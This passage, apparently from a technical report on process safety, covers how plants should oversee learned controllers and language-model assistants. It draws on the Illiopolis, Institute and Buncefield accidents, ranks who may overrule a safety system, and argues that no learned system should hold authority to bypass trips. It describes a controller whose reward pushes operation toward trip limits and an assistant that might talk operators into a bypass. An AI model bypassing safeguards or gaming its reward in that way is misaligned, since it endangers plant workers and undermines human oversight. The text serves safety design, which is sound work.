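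If a reactor overheated, the procedure called for connecting it to an empty reactor to lower the pressure and avoid a reportable release to the atmosphere. The pressure in such an emergency is well above 10 psi, so the interlock would have blocked the transfer. The previous owner, Borden Chemical, therefore fitted quick-connect emergency hoses that let operators bypass the interlock. A supervisor had to authorize their use but did not have to be present.

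However, the hose could open the valve for any purpose, not only for an emergency transfer. A transfer requires the bottom valve and the transfer valve to be open, but not the drain valve, so a second interlock that kept the drain valve closed above 10 psi would have allowed the transfer and prevented the spill. The panel was labelled with the reactor number and had lamps for the valve positions, but nothing on the lower level showed whether a reactor was running. Operators there did not normally carry radios, so they had to climb the stairs to find out why a valve would not open. A reactor pressure reading next to the switch would have shown them the reason. A safety filter that rejects a command without displaying a reason creates the same problem, because people tend to mistake an unexplained rejection for a fault.

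The plant's owners had several warnings. In 1992 a hazard team recommended replacing the hose with a bypass that needed a supervisor's key, and having supervisors witness every use. Borden did neither. A second team, in 1999, recognized that emptying a running reactor could have severe consequences, but accepted the interlock, procedures and training as sufficient. When Formosa bought the plant in 2002, it eliminated the group leaders, who knew when a bypass was justified and were usually nearby. In February 2004 another operator used the hose without permission on a running reactor. The investigation led to a 1 April deadline for a new design, but the staff could not agree on one, and the explosion happened three weeks after the deadline.

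A key would have helped, but less than one might expect. At Formosa's plant in Delaware City, two locks secured each reactor's bottom valve, and the cleaning operator and the control room operator each held one key. In May 2005 the control room operator handed over the second key without going to the reactor, as the procedure allowed. The cleaning operator unlocked the valve on the wrong reactor and released about 2,500 pounds of vinyl chloride. A second key adds protection only if its holder checks which reactor is being unlocked.

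According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, a layer of protection analysis would probably not have counted the Illiopolis interlock as an independent layer, because its bypass was easy to use and poorly controlled, and it left no trace. If a hazard team applied that rule to the vessel's SIF, the calculated frequency of a burst would go back to once in 10,000 years, however good the transmitter and valve were.

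### Institute, 2008: interlocks bypassed at start-up

The bypass at Bayer CropScience's plant in Institute, West Virginia, took place in a modern, password-protected control system. The unit made methomyl, an insecticide. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Pesticide Chemical Runaway Reaction Pressure Vessel Explosion* (2011) explains that the process left a waste liquid containing up to about 22% methomyl. A 4,500-gallon (17 cubic metre) vessel called the residue treater heated this liquid until it contained less than 0.5% methomyl, so the plant could burn it as boiler fuel.

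Methomyl gives off heat as it decomposes. In a correct start-up, operators heated clean solvent in the vessel before the residue flowed in, so the methomyl broke down about as fast as it arrived. According to EHS Today's *CSB*, an interlock system was meant to block the residue until the vessel held clean solvent at the minimum safe temperature, and intentionally overriding it was a principal cause of the accident.

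Bayer was restarting the unit in August 2008 after replacing both the vessel and the control system. With the interlock out of action, residue entered before the vessel was ready. In a vessel that is too cool, methomyl accumulates instead of decomposing. The heat of the decomposition speeds it up, and the cooler could keep up only while the average methomyl concentration stayed below about 0.5%. On the evening of 28 August the pressure climbed, and control room staff sent two employees to find out why. The vessel exploded at about 10:35 p.m. and fatally injured both of them.

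The residue treater also had a relief system, but its designers had sized it for a methomyl concentration of at most 1.0%. Adding a little over 100 gallons of the strongest residue to a vessel half full of clean solvent would reach that limit if none of the methomyl broke down. Without the solvent, the first residue to enter could be at 22 times the limit. The cooling and the relief system therefore both depended on the interlock, and a single bypass took all three out of their design range. A hazard team that counts them as separate layers needs to check for this kind of dependence before it approves any bypass.

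The new control system required a password to bypass or change a safety interlock, but this did not prevent the bypass. The board operators, who ran the unit from the control room, did not have the password, so presumably somebody who did took part or passed it on. A password controls who can bypass an interlock, and a separate analysis has to establish whether the bypass is safe. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board (CSB) found that Bayer's hazard analyses had failed to identify the scenarios that arise when people bypass safeguards during start-up. Its report, *Bayer CropScience Pesticide Waste Tank Explosion*, asked the company to examine the risk of intentional bypassing in every scenario and to cover all phases of operation.

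A plant introducing a learned controller may resemble Institute that summer in several ways. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board also blamed inadequate training, a start-up procedure that nobody had reviewed and approved, and a control board that was not properly configured for the upgraded system. Bayer had also replaced its first-line supervisors with self-directed teams between 2004 and 2007, as Formosa had abolished its group leaders. Both plants kept their written rules on bypasses but no longer had the supervisors who had been there to advise operators and check their work.

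### Who may overrule whom

The order below is consistent with the clauses of IEC 61511-1 and with the two accidents, but the standard does not rank the SIS, the operator and the different kinds of control.

| Who | Over whom | Authority | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIS | Everyone else | Trips the process and keeps it tripped until reset | Engineers have verified it for this hazard, and there may be only seconds to act |
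| Operator | SIS | May trip early, and may reset once the limit has cleared; may bypass only with separate authorization | An early trip keeps the protection, while a bypass removes it |
| Operator | Learned controller | May take over at any time, without giving a reason | The SIF remains ready if the operator is wrong |
| Operator | Conventional control | May put a loop in manual, but may not defeat an interlock | Interlocks also guard against the operator's mistakes |
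| Operator | Safety filter | May remove it only by switching off the learned controller as well | Otherwise nothing limits the network's commands |
| Safety filter | Learned controller | May change or refuse any command | Engineers can write and test its rules |
| Safety filter | Conventional control | None, though it may start a fallback | The PID loop has to work even if the filter has failed |
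| Conventional control | Learned controller | Limits the valve's range and takes over in a fallback | Engineers can calculate how it will respond |
| Learned controller | Anyone | None; it may hand back control or raise an alarm | It may be the cause of the problem, and nobody can inspect its rule |

In this order, bringing the process closer to its safe state requires little permission, and weakening protection requires a lot. Where shutting down is hazardous, as at Superior, a manual trip should start the sequence the hazard team specified rather than close everything at once.

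If the high-pressure SIF trips while operators are filling the vessel during start-up, and a separate gauge reads only 4 bar, the transmitter is almost certainly faulty. The trip still stands while technicians repair the transmitter, because the vessel is in its safe state and waiting only delays production. Operators may continue with the SIF in bypass only if a hazard analysis has already found the compensating measures adequate. A start-up crew that is behind schedule is badly placed to do that analysis on the spot. A serious objection to letting the trip stand is that frequent false trips teach people to bypass the SIF, and every restart carries its own risk. The specification therefore has to set a maximum rate of false trips for each SIF. A plant that exceeds this rate could install three transmitters and require two of them to agree before the SIF trips.

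The shutoff valve on the smaller vessel takes 15 seconds to close. Suppose that five seconds into a trip, the operator sees the pressure levelling off and wants to stop the trip to keep the unit running. The order of authority does not allow this, and the latch should make it impossible. The pressure may be levelling off only because the valve is closing, and nobody can work out in the remaining ten seconds whether the original fault has gone. In some processes, completing the trip might create a second hazard, for example by starving a furnace of the flow that cools its tubes. Clause 11.2.7 allows the specification to direct a different sequence in such cases, but the designers have to write it beforehand.

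An operator may override a learned controller that is working correctly. For example, the controller may detect signs of a coming rise in flow and open the outlet further than anyone expects. The operator thinks it has failed, takes over and closes the valve, and the pressure climbs, which can create a demand on the SIF. Letting the operator take over is still the better rule, because nobody can tell during the event which of the two is right, and the SIF is there if the operator is wrong. The controller's display can reduce the risk of a mistaken takeover by showing the pressure predicted for the next few minutes.

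At Illiopolis, too, the automatic system was right and the operator was wrong, and the interlock should have prevailed. Its one rule was that the valve must stay closed above 10 psi, which anyone could check. If a learned controller is reliably right about some condition, engineers can write that condition as an ordinary interlock, test it and give it the same authority.

A language-model assistant in the control room might compare the SIS pressure reading of 15.5 bar with its own estimate of 12 bar, conclude that the transmitter has drifted, and recommend a four-hour bypass. It may be right, but if the assistant and the learned controller were trained on the same plant data, an unfamiliar condition could mislead both. The controller would then raise the pressure while the assistant blamed the high reading on the transmitter. Whoever authorizes the bypass needs evidence that does not come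 from the assistant, such as a local gauge reading, and should use the compensating measures specified in the existing hazard analysis. The assistant could fill in the bypass form or point out that a bypass from the previous day is still active, but it should not have the password for applying one.

### Should a learned system have authority to bypass?

The argument against giving any learned system this authority has five premises:

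1. A bypass removes protection while the hazard is present.
2. A learned controller can cause the demand that the bypassed SIF would have stopped.
3. Nobody can yet put a credible upper limit on how often a learned system would bypass a SIF wrongly.
4. A wrong bypass usually has no visible effect until a demand occurs, so operating experience reveals few of the errors.
5. Plants can get the benefits of automatic bypassing without a learned system.

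The first premise follows from the definition. The second is strong if the same system controls both the process and the bypass, because a demand and a missing trip are then not independent and their probabilities cannot simply be multiplied. The second premise is weaker if a separate learned system handles bypasses, but it keeps some force if both systems depend on the same data or simulator.

The third and fourth premises can be quantified. Let q be the fraction of demands during which the learned system has wrongly bypassed the vessel's SIF. The probability of failure on demand is about 0.0088 + q, which stays within 0.01 only if q is below about 0.0012, or one demand in 800. On the original estimates, a demand reaches this SIF once in a hundred years, so operating the plant will never provide enough evidence that q is this low. In a simulator, about 2,400 independent demands without a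 wrong bypass would show it with 95% confidence. That many runs is feasible, but the result holds only if the simulated demands resemble the real ones, including those nobody anticipated. The third premise therefore seems sound for now, but it could weaken as methods of proof improve.

The fifth premise is the most open to dispute. Both accidents involved manual bypassing, and automatic management of start-up bypasses can be much better. Suppose operators start up the vessel 20 times a year and need 10 minutes each time to get above 5 bar. An operator who uses a key to override the low-pressure trip, and leaves the override on for an hour each time to allow a margin, disables the trip for 20 hours a year. Automatic logic that removes the override at 5 bar disables it for a little over 3 hours. It also doesn't rely on anyone remembering to remove the override, and it can record every use.

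If the override activates whenever the pressure is below 5 bar, it will disable the trip just when the outlet pipe ruptures. It should begin only with a deliberate start command, end for good once the pressure passes 5 bar, and expire after perhaps 15 minutes in any case. If the pressure is still low then, the vessel trips and the operators have to find out why.

This is a good argument against letting only people operate bypasses. It does not justify using learned systems, because a few lines of fixed logic in the SIS program are enough, and engineers can check them completely during validation. A learned system might do better where start-ups vary a lot, for instance by predicting that a cold vessel will need 25 minutes instead of 10. It can give that prediction to the engineers who set the timer, or to an operator who is deciding whether to begin. The fixed logic would still control when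 the override starts and ends.

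## The operator as a safeguard over a learned controller

The risk calculation for the vessel assumes that the operator deals with the 14 bar alarm nine times out of ten. Once a learned controller operates the outlet valve, the operator may also be expected to check its commands, notice odd behaviour and take over in time. Whether the calculation can still credit the operator with a tenfold reduction in risk depends mainly on how fast the pressure can rise and how much practice the operator still gets.

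### Approving, watching and responding to alarms

People use "human in the loop" for several arrangements, which differ in what happens if the operator does nothing.

| | Operator approves each action | Operator watches and can intervene | Operator responds to alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| If the operator does nothing | The valve stays where it is | The controller moves the valve | The controller moves the valve |
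| What the operator has to notice | A wrong number on the screen | A wrong trend among many normal ones | An alarm |
| Main weakness | Approval becomes a habit | Attention wanders, and a strange move may be right | The alarm may come too late |

If the controller on the vessel calculates a new valve opening every five seconds, it sends 8,640 commands in a 12-hour shift. An operator who spent two seconds approving each one would need almost five hours, and would probably stop reading them long before that. Operator approval suits less frequent decisions, such as a setpoint change every 15 minutes or the return of a retrained network to service.

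Approval also affects which safeguards a hazard team may count. Bridges, Dowell and Massello (2026), in *Human Response IPLs and Human Error Prevention IPLs*, explain that if an operator's error starts an event, the analysis cannot assume that the same operator will act correctly afterwards, because the fatigue or misunderstanding behind the error may persist. On this reasoning, an operator who approved a bad valve opening should get no credit for responding to the alarm that follows. The team can count the approval as making bad openings rarer, or count the alarm response, but it should not count both for the same person.

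*Human-controllable AI* (2025) describes the move from operating a system to supervising it, and notes that autonomous systems act faster than people can react and are often hard to understand. A supervisor of the vessel's controller also has nothing on the screen that shows the right valve opening. The operators at Yokkaichi who telephoned about unfamiliar valve moves were watching closely, and the moves turned out to be harmless. An operator who has seen fifty such moves end well has learned to wait, and waiting is the wrong response when a move is harmful.

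### When an operator's response earns a factor of ten

Layer-of-protection analysis (LOPA), the method behind the vessel's risk calculation, can count an operator's response to an alarm as risk reduction. According to *Benchmarking Industry Practices for the Use of Alarms As Safeguards* (2013), some companies allow no credit for this response and others allow a factor of 100. In a table from Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the probability that an operator fails to act is typically 0.1 per demand and 0.01 at best.

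HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions* treats an alarm as a low-integrity function if the claimed risk reduction is no more than a factor of ten. If the company claims more, the alarm, the operator and the valve together count as a safety instrumented system and have to meet IEC 61511. ISA (2016) describes a continuing debate over whether separate sensors, a dedicated panel and SIL 3 logic could justify a larger claim. The larger claim looks hard to justify, because if the electronics fail once in 2,000 demands and the operator fails once in ten, the whole chain still fails about once in ten.

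Process-safety consultants Bridges and colleagues set out the conditions for crediting an operator's response to an alarm as a safeguard, drawing on a 2015 guideline from the Center for Chemical Process Safety (CCPS), an American industry body. The alarm must be independent, the response must be able to stop the event, and the plant must keep testing that its operators can respond in time.

The vessel's 14 bar alarm shares a transmitter with the learned controller, so one falsely low reading can both cause the hazard and keep the alarm from sounding. Taking the alarm from the SIS transmitter would make it depend on the same transmitter as the trip, so the alarm needs a third transmitter to be independent of both. Logerot points out in *Operator Response to Alarm Is an IPL, Now What?* that the alarm must also not have been disabled, shelved (temporarily silenced) or suppressed. That is a real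 risk early in a new controller's use, when it sets off alarms that mean little.

HSE's *Why is alarm management an issue?* calls for a defined response to every alarm. For the vessel, a good response is to switch off the learned controller, move the outlet to its preset opening, and press the manual trip if the pressure has not begun to fall within a minute. The operator can do this without knowing the cause, and the pressure reading shows whether it has worked. "Find out why the controller is closing the valve" would be a poor response, because even an engineer with the network's weights and a week to study them might not find out.

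Bridges and colleagues want more than five minutes between the alarm and the point where action is too late if the operator can do everything from the control room, and more than ten if someone has to go out to the plant. This period should also be no more than half the process safety time. If the operator has to act before the trip at 16 bar, the pressure has 2 bar to climb after the alarm, so the five-minute minimum allows a rise of at most 0.4 bar per minute. If there are less than 15 minutes for the whole response, the plant has to support a failure probability of 0.1 with a calculation or data from drills rather than assume it. The plant can therefore assume 0.1 only if the pressure rises by no more than about 0.13 bar per minute.

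The pressure in the smaller vessel rises far faster. Even at 0.1 bar per second (6 bar per minute), it goes from normal to its limit in 80 seconds. That is too little time to credit an operator's response as a safeguard, whatever controls the valves.

On the main vessel, a controller that acts every five seconds sends at least 60 more commands during a five-minute response. The operator has to switch it off first, or it may undo each correction. A good controller can also delay the alarm by compensating for a fault, which uses up time the operator could have spent responding. If dirt is slowly blocking the outlet valve, the controller keeps the pressure at 12 bar by opening the valve from 46% to 60%, then 80%, then 100%. The pressure starts to rise only once the valve is fully open. A PID loop hides the fault in the same way. An alarm at 80% open would give the operator hours of warning.

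In *Proven Approaches to Ensuring Operators Can Respond to Critical Process Deviations*, Bridges (2017) says operators should practise until the probability of failing to act in time is below 0.1, which may take one drill per operator per alarm per year. Showing this with 95% confidence takes 29 drills without a failure. At that rate, a plant with 20 operators would need about a year and a half to complete them for each alarm. Drills of the short response described above still count after the network is retrained, because that response doesn't depend on how the network behaves.

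Failing these conditions is expensive. Without any credit for the operator, and with the original figures for everything else, the vessel would burst with a frequency of

0.1 × 0.01 × 0.0088 = 8.8×10⁻⁶ per year

or almost nine times what the company tolerates. There is also a middle position. *Using Alarms As An Independent Layer of Protection* recommends a failure probability of at least 0.5 where nobody has reviewed the alarms systematically or shown that the alarm system performs adequately. This still leaves the vessel at more than four times the target. The advice seems sensible, because floods of alarms hide the important ones. In nuclear control rooms, *Identifying NPP operator stressors using grounded theory* found that a heavy alarm load, especially with false alarms, makes it much harder to recognize the alerts that matter.

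### What the joint guidance asks for

The voluntary guidance from CISA and its eight partner agencies recommends that owners limit active control by AI without a human in the loop, because of safety concerns and delays in the AI's response. Where AI is changing control logic, it recommends that a person step in based on safety thresholds, readings from other sensors, or changes of state. It also includes a recommendation to set thresholds for returning to non-AI control, which the section on safe states covered. A later section covers the EU AI Act's own rule on human oversight.

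The request for a human in the loop could mean that a person approves every action, or only the critical ones. The first reading would rule out a controller that moves a valve every five seconds. The guidance probably doesn't intend that, since it also tells owners to use caution with AI that directly influences control, which would be unnecessary if such AI were ruled out. In its own summary, NSA (2025), one of the partners, asks for a human in the loop for critical decisions. On the vessel, a reasonable version would let the controller move the outlet freely while the pressure is between 11 and 13 bar. Outside that range, control would pass to the PID loop or the preset opening until an operator re-enabled the controller. A person would also approve every retraining and every change to the range.

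The guidance warns that problems can escalate before operators notice them, which is a reason not to rely on an operator who only watches. The warning does not apply to the intervention points if fixed logic detects the threshold and acts on it, because the operator then does not have to notice anything in the first seconds.

The guidance is firmer on language models, which "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology because they can present invented information as fact and may not be reliable enough to decide alone. Alhazmi (2026), in *Bounded Supervisory Autonomy With Large Reasoning Models for Abnormal Situation Management*, tested a similar use in a simulated chemical plant, the Tennessee Eastman process. A language model took the role that operators usually have when the ordinary control loops cannot handle a disturbance. It could change setpoints,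 switch on prepared control loops, run approved procedures or order a shutdown, but could not move a valve. Software checked each proposal against fixed limits and, for setpoint and loop changes, simulated the next six hours.

In Alhazmi's study, models from three families stabilized the plant in almost every disturbance that tripped it under its basic control loops, but conventional advanced control also kept the plant within its limits in those scenarios. The model and the checking software both used a simulator that had the exact state of the plant and the disturbance, which no real plant can provide. Even with this information, the models sometimes intervened in upsets that would have corrected themselves, abandoned correct diagnoses, or destabilized a vessel through a series of moves that had each passed the check. The study did not test human operators, so it cannot show whether a model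 would do better.

In that design, the model made decisions at least 15 minutes apart and at most 12 times in 48 hours. This pace is useful whatever one thinks of language models, because a person could read and approve every decision.

### Experiments in a simulated control room

A European research project tested how people handle upsets in a simulated plant that makes formaldehyde from methanol, with and without AI advice. In *Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*, Abbas, Amazu and colleagues (2024) compared two groups, with 47 participants in total. Both groups had on-screen procedures, and one also had a panel that showed the cause of a fault, sometimes before the alarm, and a short list of steps. The panel also displayed exact control settings suggested by a network trained with reinforcement learning, but only if they fell within a range from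 a separate probabilistic model.

The group with AI advice reacted and recovered faster, followed the prescribed settings more closely, had fewer alarms and reported a lower workload. The final state of the plant was about the same in both groups. The AI group scored lower on situational awareness, which is how well people understand what the process is doing and what it will do next. The abstract says that awareness increased, which contradicts the paper's own results. The group without AI did better on "overall performance", although this measure is based on recovery time and the AI group recovered faster. The paper also gives group sizes of 23 and 25, which do not add up to 47. These results are best treated as suggestions to test again.

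Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025), in *Managing the unexpected*, report a larger experiment on the same simulator. They recruited 92 people, mostly master's students in chemical engineering, and analysed data from 87. Each of the four groups had more support than the one before: ordinary alarms and paper procedures, then alarms sorted by priority, then on-screen procedures, then AI advice. The last two set-ups match those of the earlier study, and the participants may overlap, so the two papers should not count as independent confirmations.

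Every participant faced three upsets. In the easiest, automatic pressure control of a methanol tank failed and the participant had to regulate the nitrogen supply by hand. In the next, the main nitrogen supply failed and the backup was slow to start. In the hardest, a cooling fault threatened to overheat the reactor during a flood of alarms, and the participant had to hold it for 18 minutes until a field operator could repair the fault. The researchers estimated the probability of success with two statistical models, a Bayesian network (first figure) and a logistic regression (second figure):

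| Upset | Basic | Sorted alarms | Plus on-screen procedures | Plus AI advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure control fails | 0.99 / 0.94 | 0.99 / 0.96 | 0.99 / 0.96 | 0.98 / 0.97 |
| Nitrogen supply fails | 0.69 / 0.79 | 0.87 / 0.84 | 0.86 / 0.87 | 0.91 / 0.89 |
| Reactor overheats, alarm flood | 0.22 / 0.31 | 0.52 / 0.38 | 0.36 / 0.43 | 0.31 / 0.45 |

In the two easier upsets, AI advice made people clearly faster than on-screen procedures alone, and in the nitrogen failure it also led to better outcomes for the plant. In the alarm flood, it made no significant difference to the outcome, and the AI-advice group ranked third in one model and first in the other. Sorting the alarms reduced errors in the flood compared with the basic set-up (p = 0.034), but this was one of about thirty tests on that pair of groups, so chance could explain it.

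LOPA's factor of ten requires a success rate of 0.9. Participants reached that rate in the easiest upset, whichever kind of support they had, but fell far short of it in the alarm flood. Trained operators would presumably do better than students. But the faults in the tank scenarios began 60 seconds into the session, when everyone was alert and expecting trouble. Neither experiment tested the harder task of responding to a controller that fails after four quiet months.

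Amazu and colleagues also looked for behaviour that predicted failure. The number of alarms was among the best predictors, but the time to the first action did not predict failure. Faster reactions are therefore weak evidence that AI advice makes a plant safer. When the researchers added questionnaire scores, high workload was associated with failure and high situational awareness with success. If the earlier study is right that AI advice lowers both, the benefit of lower workload and the harm of lower awareness could partly cancel out.

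### Bainbridge's argument about lost practice

The experiments lasted minutes, but the most influential argument about operators and automation concerns months and years. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automating most of a job can make the rest of it harder:

1. Designers automate what they can and leave the operator to monitor the automation and take over when it fails.
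2. Manual skill fades without use, so an experienced operator who has only been monitoring may control the process like a beginner.
3. Someone who has not been controlling the process lacks an up-to-date picture of it, and needs time to build one.
4. People cannot keep their attention for long on a display where almost nothing happens.
5. A takeover usually comes when something has gone wrong, so it calls for more skill than ordinary control.

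As automation improves, operators get less practice, and the plant has to spend more on training them for an event that rarely happens. Alhazmi still cites this argument in relation to chemical plants, where operators handle most of the upsets that automatic control cannot.

At Yokkaichi, operators used to adjust two valves about every 15 minutes. If four crews shared the work equally, each made about 8,760 adjustments a year. Each adjustment also gave them a reason to check the level, the steam and the weather, and to see what the previous adjustment had done. With the learned controller in service, the crews make hardly any adjustments. The fallback is still manual operation, but a recruit who joined after the change may never have run the column by hand in earnest.

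The argument is strongest for this kind of fallback, where operators must resume a delicate task and continue it for hours. It is weaker for the response to the vessel's alarm, because those 8,760 adjustments dealt with slow drift in normal operation and operators did not learn from them what to do at 14 bar. Switching off a controller and setting a valve to a preset opening takes little skill, and operators can learn it from drills. A plant can therefore reduce its dependence on fading skills by falling back to a well-tuned PID loop where one is adequate, although ENEOS had no such loop for its column.

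A plant may well keep a learned controller off during start-up because the controller was not trained for it, so operators run the unit by hand when they have had little recent practice. They may also be tired. *LOPA and Human Factors* (2010) warns that if workers have put in many extra hours in the two weeks before a restart, their error rates can rise by a factor of 10 or 20. With an increase that large, an operator who normally fails one time in ten should get no credit as a safeguard.

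### Keeping the skill

Simulator training is the usual reply to Bainbridge, and a plant with a learned controller often has a simulator already, because the controller was trained on one. Crews can use it to practise handling failures that nobody would risk on the real plant. But if the simulator is wrong, operators will learn the same mistake as the controller. Trainers should therefore include faults from the plant's own records as well as simulated ones, and should not announce when a fault is coming. Even ten sessions a year would replace only a small part of the practice operators used to get from manual control, though a session on a difficult upset is more useful than a routine adjustment.

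Scheduled manual running keeps operators in practice. Suppose each of the four crews runs the column by hand for one 12-hour shift a month. Together they run it manually for 576 hours a year, or 6.6% of the time, and each crew makes 576 adjustments. If manual control gives up the whole steam saving during those hours, the average saving drops from 40% to about 37%. That loss seems modest, and the manual shifts also regularly test whether the switch to manual works. However, managers will schedule these shifts for calm weather, so the crews practise the easy part. Manual running can also cause upsets, which the hazard team has to weigh against the benefit.

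Better displays could help give operators the picture of the process they are missing. On the vessel, a screen could show the valve opening, its remaining travel, and how far the controller's command differs from what the PID loop would do. A display can also draw attention away from the process. Eye-tracking in the study by Abbas and colleagues showed that people with AI advice looked at the suggestions more than at the procedures. To reduce the work of handling alarms, *Employing Eye Trackers to Reduce Nuisance Alarms* tested ways of acknowledging an alarm by looking at it, while participants also had to keep a tank level between 20% and 60%. The choice of method affected usability ratings, but this does not show that operators catch more real faults.

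The most direct objection to Bainbridge is that relieving operators of 96 adjustments a day leaves them more time for other work. If each adjustment took two minutes, they gain more than three hours a day, and the link between high workload and failure in the formaldehyde experiment suggests that this matters. But a company may use that time to give each operator more units to run. Suppose one operator looks after ten learned controllers, each of which replaced a task like the one at Yokkaichi, and a network fault switches them all off at once. The operator then has to make 40 adjustments an hour, or one every 90 seconds, on processes that nobody has run by hand for months. The plant should therefore base its staffing on the workload after a fallback, because almost any crew will look large enough on a normal day.

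## How a learned controller changes the demands on the trip system

Even with rested, well-drilled operators, a plant can become less safe when a learned controller takes over, although nobody has touched the SIS. For a SIF in low-demand operation with no other protection layer behind it,

accident frequency = demand frequency × PFDavg

Suppose a process reaches its trip point once in ten years and the SIF has a PFDavg of 0.01. The accident frequency is 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 per year, or one accident in 1,000 years. A new controller then runs the process closer to the limit, and demands rise to one every two years. The frequency becomes 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.005 per year, or one accident in 200 years. To get back to one accident in 1,000 years, the SIF would need a PFDavg of 0.002, which would move it from SIL 1 to SIL 2.

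A learned controller may run a process closer to a limit because its reward favours production. Suppose a process normally runs at 12 bar and trips at 16. In its records, upsets push the pressure at least 4 bar above the setpoint once in ten years, and at least 3 bar above once in two years. If the process makes more product at 13 bar and the trained controller holds it there, every upset of 3 bar or more reaches the trip point, and demands on the trip system rise from 0.1 to 0.5 a year. A penalty for tripping discourages this during training only if the simulator produces such upsets about as often as the real plant does.

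### More than one demand a year

Under IEC 61511, a safety instrumented function (SIF) moves from low-demand to high-demand mode when it faces more than one demand a year. In continuous mode, the SIF keeps the process safe as part of normal operation, so its failure leads to harm almost at once. Marszal of Kenexis estimates that more than 99.9% of SIFs in the process industry are low-demand.

Multiplying by PFDavg works only while proof tests find most failures before a demand does. If demands arrive at random d times a year, a more general formula for a single channel is

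accident frequency = λ × [1 − (1 − e^(−dT))/(dT)]

where λ is the rate of dangerous undetected failures and T is the test interval, as before. The bracket is the probability that a demand arrives between the failure and the next test. When demands are rare, it is close to dT/2, which gives the simple product again. When they are frequent, it approaches 1, and the accident frequency approaches λ.

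The main vessel's SIF has a λ of 2×10⁻⁶ per hour, or 0.0175 per year, and an annual test. With no other layers, the two formulas give these results:

| Demands per year | Demand frequency × PFDavg | General formula |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | One accident in 1,140 years | One in 1,180 years |
| 1 | One in 114 years | One in 155 years |
| 12 | One in 9.5 years | One in 62 years |

At one demand a month, multiplying the demand rate by the average probability of failure on demand greatly overstates the accident frequency. The annual test also barely reduces that frequency, which would be one accident in 57 years without it.

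This is why the IEC targets for high-demand and continuous operation are failure frequencies. SIL 1 covers 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour, and SIL 2 covers 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶. The vessel's SIF meets SIL 2 in low-demand operation, but if the controller caused more than one demand a year, its dangerous failure rate of 2×10⁻⁶ per hour would only meet SIL 1.

Marszal considers the one-year line technically wrong because it assumes annual testing. A batch plant that tests a function before each of ten batches a day makes 3,650 tests a year, so even with a few demands a year, a demand would rarely reveal a fault before a test did. Conversely, if a plant tests a SIF every five years and has a demand every two years, the function counts as low-demand under the one-year line, yet a demand has a 63% chance of coming between a failure and the next test.

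A trip that acts every month has in effect become part of the control system. Training can encourage frequent trips if the simulator restarts after each one, because the controller then loses very little reward. Designers can increase the penalty for a trip, but the hazard team still needs to know how often the trained controller reaches the trip point.

### The limit of 10⁻⁵ per hour

When a hazard team treats the basic process control system (BPCS) as a possible cause of accidents, clause 8.2.2 of IEC 61511-1 bars the team from assuming fewer than 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour, unless the company has built the BPCS to the standard. That rate is 0.088 failures a year, or one in about 11 years, which most companies round to 0.1 a year.

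Kenexis explains that 10⁻⁵ per hour is also where SIL 1 begins for a control loop in continuous mode. A company that claims a lower failure rate is claiming a SIL 1 controller and has to design, operate and test the loop accordingly. Engineers often complain that the limit is too pessimistic, and Marszal agrees, since at 0.1 failures per loop per year, a small plant with 100 loops would have a dangerous loop failure almost every month. He still defends the figure because people often change a BPCS without a formal review, and a loop that an operator has left in manual will not respond to an upset.

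Clause 8.2.2 sets the lowest failure rate a team may assume, but that rate is not justified for every controller. The usual figure of 0.1 describes conventional loops. A learned controller normally keeps the old transmitter and valve, which can still fail as before, and may also give a wrong output in unfamiliar conditions. *Comparison of a single initiating event verses a multiple initiating event approach* (Chambers, 2020) discusses how LOPA deals with several causes of the same accident. If a team leaves out a new cause, the estimated accident frequency will be too low.

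On the main vessel, the outlet valve sticks shut 0.1 times a year. If the learned controller also wrongly closes it 0.1 times a year, the burst frequency doubles to about 1.8×10⁻⁶ per year, which exceeds the company's target of 10⁻⁶. The vessel would meet the target only if the controller made this error less than about once in 70 years, or 1.6×10⁻⁶ times per hour. Under clause 8.2.2, the team cannot assume a rate that low, so the vessel needs either more protection or a restriction on what the controller can do.

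The usual figure of 0.1 a year is easier to justify for a controller that can only move a setpoint between 11 and 13 bar, because a working PID loop keeps the pressure well away from the trip point even when the controller chooses a poor setpoint. If the controller moves the valve directly, that figure needs supporting evidence.

### Buncefield, 2005

The accident at the Buncefield oil depot in Hertfordshire, England, shows how far a control-side failure rate can be from the usual assumption, although the depot had no learned controller. *Buncefield*, an account by HSE and the Environment Agency as the Competent Authority, describes a petrol tank with an automatic gauge and a separate high-level switch. Supervisors used the gauge to control filling, and its readings also triggered three alarms. The switch was meant to close the incoming pipelines if the level rose too far.

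At 3:05 a.m. on 11 December 2005, the gauge stuck while the tank was filling. The displayed level stayed constant, so none of the alarms sounded. The high-level switch also failed. It needed a padlock to hold its test lever in the working position, but the installers had not fitted one because they thought it was only there to prevent tampering. By 5:37 a.m. petrol was spilling from the roof vents. Shortly before the explosion, the flow in the pipeline rose from 550 to 900 cubic metres per hour without the supervisors' knowledge. The vapour spread about 360 metres across and exploded just after 6 a.m. The explosion injured more than 40 people, and the fire lasted five days. HSE's *Buncefield response* says that the courts ordered five companies to pay almost £10 million in fines and costs.

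The gauge had stuck 14 times since the tank returned to service on 31 August, or about 50 times a year, which is 500 times the usual rate of 0.1 a year. Many of these failures put no demand on the switch because supervisors noticed them and freed the gauge. But any failure during filling could have led to a demand, and with the switch inoperable, every demand would have caused an overflow unless somebody intervened.

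Supervisors had also been running the tanks closer to their limits. The depot's throughput had quadrupled since the late 1960s, and pressure on storage space led them to sometimes fill tanks past the "high" alarm and occasionally past the "high-high" one. The Competent Authority found that the site depended more on the switch because the gauge was unreliable, and more on the gauge because the switch was frequently inoperable. Management had not looked at the two together. A hazard team that reviews a learned controller without checking the condition of the trip could make the same mistake.

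Technicians left the lever unsecured after periodic tests, so the testing had not protected the switch. The formula λT/2 assumes that each test leaves the function working. Here a test could disable it, and the probability of failure on demand would then be close to 1 until somebody found the error.

After the accident, HSE's *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites* (2009) made fully automatic overfill protection at SIL 1 the benchmark for large petrol tanks. It also repeats the investigators' recommendation that SIL assessments assume realistic reliability for tank gauges. Later versions of the gauge system could raise an alarm when the displayed level did not match the filling data. The same check would be useful on a learned controller's inputs, because a frozen level reading looks much like very steady control.

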